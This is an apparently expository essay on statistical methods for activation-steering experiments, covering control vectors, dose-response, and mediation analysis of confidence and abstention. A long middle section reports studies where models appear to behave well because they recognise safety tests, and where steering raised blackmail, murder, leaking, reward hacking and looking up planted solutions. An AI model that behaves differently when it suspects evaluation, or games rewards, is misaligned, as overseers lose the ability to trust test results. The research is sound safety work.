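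Perplexity needs a lower threshold as well as an upper one, because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore has low perplexity. Jeong found that the chat version of Gemma 3 repeated itself while its perplexity fell by two-thirds. The perplexity of Gemma 2 without chat training fell further, from 29.8 to 5.0, yet Jeong counts its text as coherent. In Mistral, bamdad found the largest apparent effect on formality at a layer where the perplexity was about 8.5 and the text was degenerate and repetitive.

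Fluent output doesn't show that a steered model can still do the task either. In the button experiment, none of the 32B model's replies were malformed under the pain vector at a dose of 1.5, but its choices depended on the order of the buttons. Even at 1.0, it named the harmful button on 52% of prompts both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. Its factual knowledge was intact, with 138 of 200 answers correct compared with 137 unsteered. The checks therefore have to cover the skill that the outcome relies on, in this case reading two options and answering the question about them.

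The 72B model failed a simpler check. On easy two-option questions it scored 100% without steering and 76.5% with it, as if it were guessing on 47% of them. Guessing that often would by itself raise the rate of choosing the harmful button from 0% to about 24%. The model chose to delete the photos 51% of the time, so guessing could account for nearly half of the effect.

Removing unreadable replies afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 20% of replies advise seeing a doctor at baseline. At a high dose, 60 of 100 replies are unreadable and 20 of the remaining 40 advise seeing a doctor. The rate is now 50% of readable replies but still 20% of all replies. The rate among readable replies may have risen only because the dose mostly made unreadable the replies that would have suggested rest. Below the limit, few replies should be unreadable, and the experimenter can report them as a separate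 outcome at every dose.

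## Steering against evaluation awareness, and control vectors that moved behaviour as much

A smooth curve below the coherence limit shows that a vector changes behaviour, but not that the concept it represents is responsible, because a different vector of the same length might have changed behaviour just as much. Researchers faced this problem when they used steering to find out whether models behave well in safety tests because they recognise that they are being tested.

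Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. If a model refrains from blackmail only when it suspects a test, a low blackmail rate in the laboratory is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, which ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment scenarios and scored how often models recognised the test and adjusted their responses. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no verbalised awareness in most of the open models it surveyed on such scenarios, and found that removing system prompt instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated it even in capable models. The rates evidently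 depend a lot on the prompt, and perhaps on how researchers count awareness.

Comparing runs where the model remarks that it is being tested with runs where it doesn't wouldn't show whether that awareness changes its behaviour. An especially contrived scenario might both arouse suspicion and give the model a weak reason to blackmail anyone. Researchers therefore try to change the awareness itself. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this by editing the model's parameters, while most other studies add or subtract a steering vector.

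Steering against evaluation awareness works in at least one case where the right answer is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed, even during evaluation. But a habit that researchers tied to evaluation may be easier to switch off than one that arose by itself.

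### Steering in three system cards

Anthropic has steered its own models against evaluation awareness and published the results in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises two of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered with contrasts such as fictional versus real scenarios, and with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations. Verbalised awareness fell, and misaligned responses sometimes became more common. For Claude Opus 4.5, similar steering also reduced verbalised awareness but hardly changed the rate of misalignment.

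Hua tentatively attributes the result to a change in training. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on prompts that resembled the test scenarios and Opus 4.5 was not, so Opus's good behaviour may have depended less on believing it was being tested. But Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 only at the middle layer, and Hua suspects that steering several layers would have suppressed evaluation awareness more fully.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment at all layers, with four vectors:

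- evaluation against deployment, averaged over a variety of system prompts from Hua and colleagues
- the same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with activations recorded at the last token
- an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, against an AI having a conversation
- a fictional scenario against a real one

As controls, Anthropic built several vectors from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic calls these random vectors in the card, but each is a difference between two texts. Anthropic subtracted the vectors at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 corresponds to the average activation norm at the middle layer. This was roughly the largest strength that kept odd outputs negligible.

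In automated audits, where another model probes Claude for bad behaviour, subtracting the third vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced verbalised awareness. The other three vectors and the controls had substantially smaller effects on both. The increase in misaligned behaviour came mostly from cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. With the vector subtracted, Opus 4.6 showed more misaligned behaviour than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

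The vector that reduced awareness most also increased misbehaviour most, which is some evidence that the two are linked. But subtracting this vector also pushes the model towards ordinary conversation with a user, which might make it more compliant whether or not it believes it is being tested, and the misbehaviour the audits found was mainly helping people it shouldn't. Anthropic raises another possibility, that the model recognises misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also ask this with real users.

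Results on the other evaluations hardly changed. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and helping to deceive users stayed near zero under every vector, even where verbalised awareness fell substantially. Two tests of biology knowledge gave no sign that the model had been hiding its ability.

Verbalised awareness may also fall further than awareness itself. One reply to Hua points out that steering could make a model less likely to mention a test without making it less aware of one. Anthropic checked this on the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated remarks about testing. It also reduced the unspoken awareness that the oracle reported, but that awareness remained fairly common.

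That remaining level is hard to interpret. Anthropic counted a transcript as aware if the oracle's output mentioned a test at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens. If each token had an independent 5% chance of producing such a mention, 92% of transcripts would count as aware. Halving that chance would lower the share only to 72%, so a large fall in awareness could look small.

### A book on the bottom shelf

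The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* is a machine-written news article that describes the results second-hand and gives no rates or run counts.

The team used Anthropic's contrasts on the blackmail scenario, steered at all layers, and tracked the model's scores in mathematics and function calling to check that it still worked. One of the many control vectors it tested came from a pair of sentences in which a woman places a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf. This vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' evaluation prompts did.

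Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none and led the model to remark frequently that the scenario was a test. The effect of some vectors reversed as the strength increased, as happened on many of the curves in other steering experiments. One vector could also reduce verbalised awareness while making blackmail rarer in the runs where the model didn't mention a test. If awareness were suppressing blackmail, one would expect blackmail to become more common in those runs.

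According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show real gaming of evaluations, but it advises caution about safety claims based on steering. Two further vectors meant to change what the model thinks a test is for seemed at least as effective as those that suppress the idea of a test.

Shelves don't need any connection with blackmail for this to happen. For a small push, the change in the log odds of a behaviour is approximately

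change in log odds ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the log odds fastest. Unless v is exactly at right angles to g, adding it pushes the behaviour one way and subtracting it pushes the other. About half of all unrelated vectors would make blackmail more common when added, and the other half when subtracted. Opposite effects in opposite directions are therefore what one should expect from almost any vector, and they are no evidence that it represents something relevant.

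The starting rate also limits how large an effect can look, as it did for Gemma's blackmail rate of 86%. A shift of 1 in the log odds raises a rate of 2% only to 5%. Blackmail in Opus 4.6 stayed near zero, so the controls could have shifted its log odds as much as they did in GLM-5 with little visible effect. The lack of a visible effect in one model therefore doesn't show that the same control is inert in another.

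Matching vectors by length may also favour the control, because pushes of equal length can be very different doses when each is measured against the distance between the prompts that define its vector. If the testing and conversation prompts are 10 apart and the two sentences about the book are only 2 apart, the control vector gets a dose five times as large.

### An automated grader or a human one

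Another team asked the narrower question of whether Qwen3.6-27B behaves differently when it expects a script, instead of a person, to grade its answer. They wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one announced an automatic check and the other a human evaluation. The team averaged the differences in activations at the last token and added the result at layer 36. Positive doses push towards the automated grader.

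The team describes the work as an early update. The effects of steering went well beyond coding. When steered towards the automated grader, the model more often took part in a killing and in corporate espionage in Anthropic's scenarios, and it scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In text-based adventure games it sought more power and caused more physical harm, but it deceived and manipulated other characters less. Blackmail became slightly less common. Against a strong chess engine, the model thought more about cheating but didn't cheat more often. When steered towards the human grader, it played fair much more often.

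The team had also accidentally left the correct solutions to 100 programming tasks in the software's history. The model looked for them in 6 attempts when steered towards the human grader, 11 without steering and 15 when steered towards the automated grader. The trend test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and Newcombe's interval for the 9-point difference between the two steered conditions is 0.4 to 18 points. The rate of solving the tasks, legitimately or otherwise, didn't change significantly.

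A reader of the study posted an informal test with a control that the team had not included, a random vector of the same length. The reader calls the test rushed. The table compares results for the team's grader vector and the random one. The test measures reward hacking as a gap, which is larger when replies satisfy a stated grading rule at the expense of their general quality.

| Outcome | Vector | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
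|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | grader | 14% | 54% | 88% | 84% |
| Murder | random | 54% | 66% | 72% | 36% |
| Leaking | grader | 34% | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| Leaking | random | 94% | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| Reward-hacking gap | grader | 5 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Reward-hacking gap | random | 17 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA score | grader | 88% | 87% | 82% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA score | random | 85% | 84% | 85% | 86% |

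The random vector produced a clean dose-response curve for leaking. All the murder and leaking rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 runs per condition. If that is the number of runs, the random vector's leaking trend is 5.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about one in ten million.

The random vector had little effect on reward hacking and TruthfulQA, so the grader vector's effects on those two outcomes look more specific. The same random vector had a large effect on a third outcome, so researchers have to judge a control separately for each outcome.

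### Splitting the vector in two

The prompts about an automated grader differ from those about a human one in more than the grader. The script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while the person rates how good it is. The reader therefore wrote prompts for all four combinations of a machine (M) or human (H) judging correctness (C) or overall quality (Q), and defined

- evaluator = ½ [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]
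- criterion = ½ [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The evaluator direction and the criterion direction add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original prompts. The same design would separate worry from serious symptoms. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction, 0.76 with the criterion direction, and 0.54 with a contrast between machines and humans that involved no grading.

The reader then took each direction, removed the part it shared with the other, and steered with what was left. The intervals are Newcombe intervals, again assuming 50 independent runs per condition.

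| Vector | Change in murder from −0.3 to +0.3 (points) | Change in leaking from −0.3 to +0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +70 (53 to 80) | +58 (40 to 71) |
| Evaluator only | +42 (23 to 57) | +8 (−6 to 22) |
| Criterion only | +70 (53 to 80) | +54 (36 to 67) |
| Random | −18 (−36 to 1) | −46 (−60 to −29) |

The criterion vector affected leaking nearly as much as the original vector did, while the evaluator vector had little effect. For reward hacking, the evaluator vector raised the gap from 8 to 30, almost as much as the original did, but the criterion vector raised it only from 11 to 16. If these results hold up, the original vector combines two treatments that affect different outcomes, and calling it an automated-grader vector would be misleading for leaking.

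The random vector's 46-point change makes the leaking result less certain, because 46 of the criterion vector's 54 points could be accidental.

The team that built the original vector also compared prompts that didn't mention grading with the prompts for each grader, which gave one vector for the human and one for the script. The two vectors had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, so they have much in common, perhaps because both represent the presence of a grader. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. If their lengths were equal, the difference would be √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63, times as long as either vector and at right angles to their average.

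Steering towards the human grader along the vector built without the automated prompts reduced misalignment, but steering away didn't increase it. The team concluded that the extra misalignment from the original vector came mainly from its automated end. Adding a neutral third condition can show which end is responsible, which a contrast between two conditions can't do alone.

An informal test on Llama 3.1 8B also used a two-by-two design, this time to separate a prompt's format from whether it was an evaluation. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that the resulting direction still distinguished evaluation from deployment with an AUROC of about 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt had about an 81% chance of a higher reading than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Format therefore can't account for all of the direction's ability to detect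 a test. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it underperforms on purpose.

### What each control rules out

Each kind of control vector removes a different rival explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect | Pushes along directions that vary in real text have more effect than random ones |
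| Vector at right angles to the target | The effect doesn't depend on the target direction | The target direction contains a second concept |
| Unrelated contrast | Any vector built from a pair of texts has the effect | The target's texts differ in something besides the concept |
| Target with the opposite sign | Disturbance that is the same in both directions | The vector contains the wrong concept |

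A random vector is in principle the weakest test of the four. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, its component along g is typically 1/√4096, or one sixty-fourth, that of a vector of the same length pointing along g, so it should do little at small doses. Differences between real texts lie along directions that a model uses to represent something, and later layers probably respond more strongly to those. The leaking results show that a random vector can still have a large effect, at least at strengths where the small-push approximation may no longer hold.

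To make a control u exactly orthogonal to a target v of length one, the experimenter subtracts the part they share:

u′ = u − (u · v) v

Subtracting the target component from a random control vector changes almost nothing, since in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between the two is typically about 0.016. The subtraction matters more for a contrast vector such as machines versus humans, which has a cosine of 0.54 with the grader vector and would otherwise add a good deal of it. But vectors that are orthogonal at the steered layer can still feed the same computation in later layers. The subtraction may also remove part of the control concept if the two concepts really overlap.

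For the opposite-sign control, the experimenter compares the average of the two steered rates with the baseline. Disturbance tends to move both rates in the same direction, which shifts the average. A directional effect moves them in opposite directions, so it tends to cancel out in the average unless a rate approaches 0% or 100%.

The reader's random vector had different effects in the two scenarios. For murder, the average of the two rates was 69% at a strength of 0.1 and 45% at 0.3, which looks like disturbance. For leaking, the averages were 70% and 71%, so the effect was almost purely directional, and the vector passed the opposite-sign test despite being random. The grader vector's average for murder also fell, from 71% to 49%, so part of its effect at −0.3 may be disturbance too, although the ceiling at 100% would also lower the average somewhat.

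A control vector cannot remove an unwanted concept from the target vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task in which models label one sentence as contradicting another or following from it (entailment). When the models got contradictions wrong, they nearly always answered "entailment". A vector built from the difference between successes and failures therefore mostly captured the two labels, and steering with it risked overriding the answer without improving the reasoning. With a vector built by another common method, accuracy on true cases of entailment fell to 44.2%.

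A vector that favours one answer label would look specific when compared with a random vector that has no effect. The problem shows up only in items where the other label is correct. Kwon's messages that asked for criticism revealed a similar problem, because the recognition vector suppressed feedback there too. The paper suggests balancing the labels among the successes and failures before subtracting, or removing the parts of the vector that directly favour an answer word.

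### The target's effect minus the control's

Showing that an effect is specific to the target vector requires comparing the target with the control directly. Experimenters often infer specificity from a significant effect for the target and a non-significant one for the control, which isn't enough. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of 100 runs at baseline, 34 with the target and 31 with the control. The target's effect is 14 points, with an interval of 2 to 26, and the control's is 11 points, with an interval of −1 to 23. Only the target's effect is significant, but the two effects differ by only 3 points, with an interval of −10 to 16.

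The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two effects, which could be called the specificity contrast:

(target − baseline) − (control − baseline) = target − control

When both vectors share a baseline, it cancels out of the difference between their effects, so Newcombe's interval for two rates applies directly to the steered conditions. In the worry experiment, 48 of 100 replies recommended a doctor with the worry vector at a dose of 4, and 22 of 100 did with the random vector. The difference is 26 points, with an interval of 13 to 38. If the control had its own baseline, the interval would have to include the uncertainty in all four rates.

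The subtraction needs more care when a control has a large effect. From −0.3 to +0.3, the grader vector raised leaking by 58 points and the random vector lowered it by 46, so the contrast is 104 points. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. If the same vector had been drawn with every sign reversed, the control would have raised leaking by 46 points, and the contrast would be 12, with an interval of −10 to 34. Chance would therefore determine whether the evidence looked overwhelming or almost absent. The shelf control has the same problem, because nothing about evaluation awareness determines whether the top or the bottom shelf should count as positive.

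The hypothesis determines the target vector's sign. For control vectors, the typical size of their effects in either direction matters, and a single vector gives a very poor estimate of it.

### One control vector is a sample of one

Running a control vector a thousand times instead of fifty would give a precise rate for that vector, but it would not show how much the rate varies from one control vector to the next. The vectors are the independent units here, as scenarios are when an experiment collects many responses to each.

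A simple test ranks the vectors by the size of their effects, ignoring the direction. If the target is no different from the controls, it is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. The probability that it comes first among k controls is

1 ÷ (k + 1)

If the target vector affects behaviour no differently from the control vectors, it still has a 50% chance of ranking first against one control. To lower that chance to 5%, the experimenter needs 19 controls, each tested at the same dose and with the same number of runs as the target.

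She can manage with fewer controls if she assumes that their effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero. She divides the target's effect by the root mean square of the controls' effects and compares the result with a t-distribution with k degrees of freedom. The ratio has to exceed 2.2 with ten controls and 12.7 with one. The grader vector would have had to change leaking by 584 points to stand out from a single control with a 46-point effect.

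Suppose the researcher with the worry vector draws ten random vectors and runs each 100 times at a dose of 4. They produce 14, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 28 and 31 replies that recommend a doctor. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is 5.1, little more than the 4.1 that chance alone would produce between batches of 100 runs with the same vector. A 95% prediction interval for one more such control is

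22 ± 2.26 × 5.1 × √(1 + 1/10) = 10 to 34

The worry vector's 48 replies are well outside this range. If the ten controls had averaged the same but with a standard deviation of 15, the range would have extended to 58 and included the 48. One control with 22 replies would not have been enough to tell these two cases apart.

Choosing the controls after seeing the results can mislead in both directions. A researcher who hopes to show that an effect is specific to the evaluation vectors can report only the control with the smallest effect. Conversely, the UK team tested many unrelated contrasts on GLM-5 and may have chosen the book shelf contrast as its example because its effect was among the largest. Without the rates for all the contrasts, readers can't tell whether the evaluation vectors would rank near the top or in the middle.

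## Confidence and abstention, where the internal variable is measured after the dose

Even with nineteen control vectors, an experimenter could show only that few other vectors of that size change the model's advice as much as the worry vector does. That wouldn't establish that the worry vector made the model more worried. To find out whether a dose reached its target, an experimenter has to measure the target after giving the dose, as Van Gelder's team did with blood levels.

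In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards higher or lower confidence, recorded how often it declined to answer, and then estimated how much of the steering's effect on abstention went through confidence.

### Four phases and a fifth option

The questions come from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, which the team turned into multiple choice. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The experiment had four phases:

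1. The model picked one of four answers to each of 1,000 questions.
2. It saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
3. The team steered the model on 500 of these questions.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

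The team calculated confidence from the model's scores for the answer tokens "1" to "5". Language models tend to give their first choice too high a probability, so the team divided every score z by a constant τ before converting the scores to probabilities:

confidence in option i = e^(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ/τ)

They used 1,000 other questions to choose the τ that best matched confidence to accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 60% confidence would be right about 60% of the time. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, τ was 5.1. Scaling keeps the options in the same order, but an option that leads another by 2 points goes from being 7.4 times as probable to only 1.5 times.

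Gemma's confidence was a fairly weak guide to correctness on the test questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time. Confidence predicted abstention better. When Gemma's confidence in the first phase was 0.1 higher, its odds of abstaining in the second were 43% lower, after adjusting for question difficulty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen models also abstained more on questions where they had been less confident.

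### Abstention from 66.5% to 7%

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma. They built the vector from questions outside the test set, using activations at the last token of the second-phase prompt, just before the answer. They considered only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and ranked them by

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

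They then took 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, balanced so that neither group was skewed towards a particular option number. Confidence in the best answer averaged 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

The team scaled this vector to 3% of the activation norm, then multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, in either direction. The largest dose was therefore 6% of the norm, close to the 5% used in the worry experiment. They steered one layer at a time, and the effect peaked at layer 31 of 62. The main results average over layers 30 to 40.

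The table gives the abstention rates at the two extremes, with Newcombe intervals that treat the 500 questions as independent. The change in margin comes from the paper's fitted slope of 0.107 per unit of strength.

| Strength | Fitted change in margin | Abstention rate | Change from baseline in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.21 | 66.5% | +38 (32 to 44) |
| 0 | 0 | 28.2% | |
| +2 | +0.21 | 7.0% | −21 (−26 to −17) |

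The two doses had almost equal and opposite effects on the odds of abstaining, although the effects look lopsided in percentage points. The negative dose multiplied the odds by 5.1, and the positive dose divided them by 5.2.

Without steering, confidence averaged 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. At a steering strength of −2, the fitted margin was −0.09, so average confidence was higher for abstaining.

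The paper also reports that abstention fell by 15.3 points per unit of strength. Dividing by 0.107 gives 143 points per unit of margin, or about 14 points for every 0.1. This ratio is a causal effect only if the vector changes abstention through confidence alone. The effect per point of neighbourhood poverty depends on the same kind of assumption.

### Plotting the response against the exposure

Measuring the variable after the dose can show whether it moved in the intended direction and by how much. Researchers can then plot the response against the measured variable as well as against the coefficient. In the worry experiment, the curve bends only a little when plotted against the coefficient, but when it is plotted against the worry reading, its slope about triples, from 9 points per unit in the first step to 28 in the second. As before, the advice could be responding more strongly at high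 worry readings, or the dose could be affecting it by a route other than worry.

Doing this properly requires the measured confidence at each dose, which the paper shows in charts. The slope of 0.107 isn't enough, because a fitted straight line only rescales the doses.

Steering at many layers allows a stronger test. The same strength will change confidence more at some layers than at others. Suppose a strength of 1 at layer 31 and a strength of 2 at layer 40 both lower confidence by 0.1. If steering affects abstention only through confidence, the two should produce the same abstention rate. If one produces much more abstention, the vector must also be affecting abstention in some other way.

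### A probe that confirms every dose

Measuring the variable after the dose shows little if the experimenter reads it at the steered layer along the direction she steered, because that reading rises by the size of the dose whatever the model does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a probe's own direction to the activations, scaled so that one unit of the coefficient equals the gap between the average readings of texts with and without the behaviour. A dose of one therefore always raises the average reading of texts without the behaviour to that of texts with it. A random vector would pass the same check if the experimenter read the activations along it.

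*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reads and steers along one direction, which it built from 16 pairs of prompts. It tested the readings on four separate datasets and compared them with readings along random directions. These are good checks on whether the probe measures the concept in ordinary text, but they can't show that an injection worked.

*Stories in Space* (2026) shows that checking only the steered layer can lead to the wrong conclusion that a dose was delivered. Adding a probe's weights at a single layer raised the readings there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When the experimenters steered at a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output.

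Using a different probe at the same layer doesn't help much. If the second probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, a dose of 4 raises its reading by 2, again by arithmetic.

Reading at a later layer is better but not quite enough, because the injected vector stays in the residual stream unless something removes it. The rise of 1.8 in the worry reading at a dose of 4 may only reflect what remains of the injected vector.

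The researcher can avoid this problem by training a new probe at the later layer, on different texts, and making it orthogonal to the steering vector, as she would with a control vector. The injected vector can't change this probe's reading directly, so if the reading still rises, the layers in between must have computed something from the injection. The rise could still come from the hospital-related content in her vector, unless the new probe's training texts separate worry from illness.

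A very accurate probe doesn't reliably mark a good place to steer. In three models that process sound and images as well as text, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through the layers, whereas the most accurate probes were at 29%, 81% and 100%. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of speech recognition models. The correlation was 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper but 0.64 for age in another model, so probes can sometimes narrow the search for a layer to steer.

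Kumaran and colleagues avoid the circular probe by taking confidence from the model's output, after every layer has run, rather than reading it along the steering vector. This creates a different problem that shows up in their mediation analysis.

### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that goes through a measured variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. With steering strength X and mediator M, it fits two regressions:

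M = aX + error

log odds of abstaining = c′X + bM

One unit of steering changes the mediator by a, and one unit of the mediator changes the log odds by b, so the indirect effect is a × b. The calculation behind the housing ratio assumes that the direct effect, c′, is zero, while mediation analysis is meant to estimate it.

The team used two mediators. The first is the change in the margin from its unsteered value on the same question. The second, which they call the policy shift, is the change in the probability of abstaining at a given level of confidence in the best answer. They obtained the policy shift by fitting separate curves to the steered and unsteered runs. Effects below are changes in the log odds of abstaining per unit of steering strength.

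| Path | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of total, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the margin | 0.107 × −5.15 = −0.55 | −0.65 to −0.47 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.0038 × 56.6 = −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.19 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | −0.24 to −0.09 | |
| Total, from a separate regression | −0.82 | −0.89 to −0.67 | |

The intervals for the indirect effects come from a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, which is the right way to handle many runs of the same question. But the interval for the direct effect doesn't contain its own estimate, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

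The shares are hard to interpret as well. The two indirect effects come to 93% of the total and the direct effect to another 39%, so the three parts add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82. The paper attributes this to the logistic regression, and it is a known property of the method. Adding predictors tends to make the other coefficients larger, so the parts and the total are on different scales. As shares of −1.09, about 50% of the effect goes through confidence (the margin), 20% goes through the policy shift and 29% is direct.

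The team derived the policy shift from curves fitted to the abstentions, so it describes part of the outcome and is not something they observed between the steering and the decision.

### Causes that the mediator and the outcome share

The team set the steering strength, so comparisons between strengths are protected from confounding as they would be under random assignment. This protection covers the total effect and a, the effect of steering on confidence. It doesn't cover b, the effect of confidence on abstention, because the team didn't assign the model's confidence. If something else affects both confidence and abstention, the estimate of b will be wrong.

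Kumaran and colleagues address one such cause, question difficulty. If steering raised confidence more on easy questions, and the model also abstained less on those, confidence would appear to mediate an effect that was due to difficulty. They compared each question with itself, then added a difficulty score based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs. With these controls, confidence mediated 71.0% of the effect, or 70.5% when the score was based on Gemma's own runs, so difficulty evidently doesn't explain the result.

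A common cause inside the vector is harder to rule out. Suppose the vector raises the model's willingness to commit to an answer, and does so more on some questions than on others. Each unit of willingness raises the confidence measure by 0.1 and lowers the log odds of abstaining by 0.8, and confidence itself has no effect on abstention. The rise in measured confidence on each question will then be proportional to the rise in willingness. The regression will estimate b as −0.8 ÷ 0.1 = −8 and the direct effect as zero, so it will wrongly attribute the whole effect to confidence.

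No measure of difficulty would reveal this. Control vectors might show whether the effect was unusual for steering of this strength, but the paper compares it only with steering in the opposite direction and with no steering.

### The margin already contains the decision

The most serious problem is that the main mediator and the outcome are nearly the same thing. Gemma always picked its most probable option, and dividing the scores by τ doesn't change their order. It therefore abstained exactly when the margin was below zero. Since

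margin after steering = margin before steering + change in margin

anything that makes Gemma abstain has to do so by lowering the margin. A vector that did nothing except raise the score of the token "5" would also appear to work through confidence.

If a question has the average unsteered values, 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, raising the scaled score of "5" by 1 increases the probability of abstaining to 0.48. Because the probabilities must add up to one, confidence in the best answer falls to 0.26, even though the scores of the four answers haven't changed. For the same reason, the correlation of −0.89 between the changes in the two confidences isn't very informative. The team interpreted it as a coordinated shift from abstaining to answering.

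The regression attributes only part of the effect to the margin because it includes the change in the margin but not its starting value. A fall of 0.2 makes Gemma abstain on a question whose margin started at 0.1, but not on one whose margin started at 0.5.

The team's results from the fourth phase point to the same problem. They compared two measures of GPT-4o's confidence, one from the first phase and one from the prompt that offered abstention. The second measure had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and once it was known, the instructed threshold hardly helped predict abstention. The team concluded that this measure reflected the decision instead of the belief behind it. The mediator in the steering experiment also comes from a prompt that offered abstention.

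The same ambiguity affects the steering vector. It may partly represent an inclination to choose option 5, because the two groups of questions differed in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27) as well as in confidence in the best answer (0.64 against 0.29). The team deliberately built the vector from the second phase because experimenters usually take steering vectors from the context where they will use them.

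It would help to recalculate confidence as the best answer's share of the probability given to the four real answers. In the example with the token "5", this share is 49% before the change (0.37 of 0.75) and still 49% after it. If steering raised this share, it would have changed how strongly the model preferred one answer over the others. Kumaran and colleagues calculate confidence this way to compare the first two phases, but not in the mediation analysis.

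The experiment shows that a small push along this vector greatly changes how often Gemma abstains, but the mediation analysis adds little evidence that confidence is the reason.

### Measuring confidence in a separate run

An independent check would be to ask the steered model how confident it is, in a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining. The team collected such ratings only without steering. After the first phase, they showed each model its answer and had it choose from ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probability-based measure.

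Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered the confidence ratings themselves, also in Gemma 3 27B. Steering worked at the line break just after the answer, at layers 21 to 25, but not at the last token before the answer, where the abstention experiment steered. The abstention vector may therefore have changed which option the model picked without changing the confidence it would report. This evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different questions and vectors.

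*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up study, gives stronger evidence that an internal state related to confidence affects abstention. Models first answered and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to stand by it. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction taken from the first step and specific to the confidence ratings changed the later decision. That direction is unlikely to reflect an inclination to choose an abstention option, because the first step didn't offer one.

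But results from the same study cast doubt on whether the direction represents confidence in being right. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, the ratings predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran concludes that the rating and the decision both reflect an internal readiness to commit, and explicitly doesn't claim that one causes the other. The willingness example has the same causal structure, and mediation analysis gives the wrong answer there.

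Experimenters on language models can set the mediator directly, which the transplant doctors could not do. In their study of ratings, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. As a control, they copied activations between two high-confidence questions, and the rating shifted much less. The low-confidence activations therefore carried some information about confidence, and the drop was not just a disturbance from swapping in another question's activations.

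The researcher with the worry vector could use this to test her mediator. She would steer at a dose of 4 as before, then, ten layers later, reset the activations along her worry probe to their unsteered level. If the rate of advice to see a doctor fell from 48% back to about 20%, the effect would depend on the probe's direction. If it stayed near 48%, the vector would be changing the advice in some other way, even though the worry reading rises with every dose.

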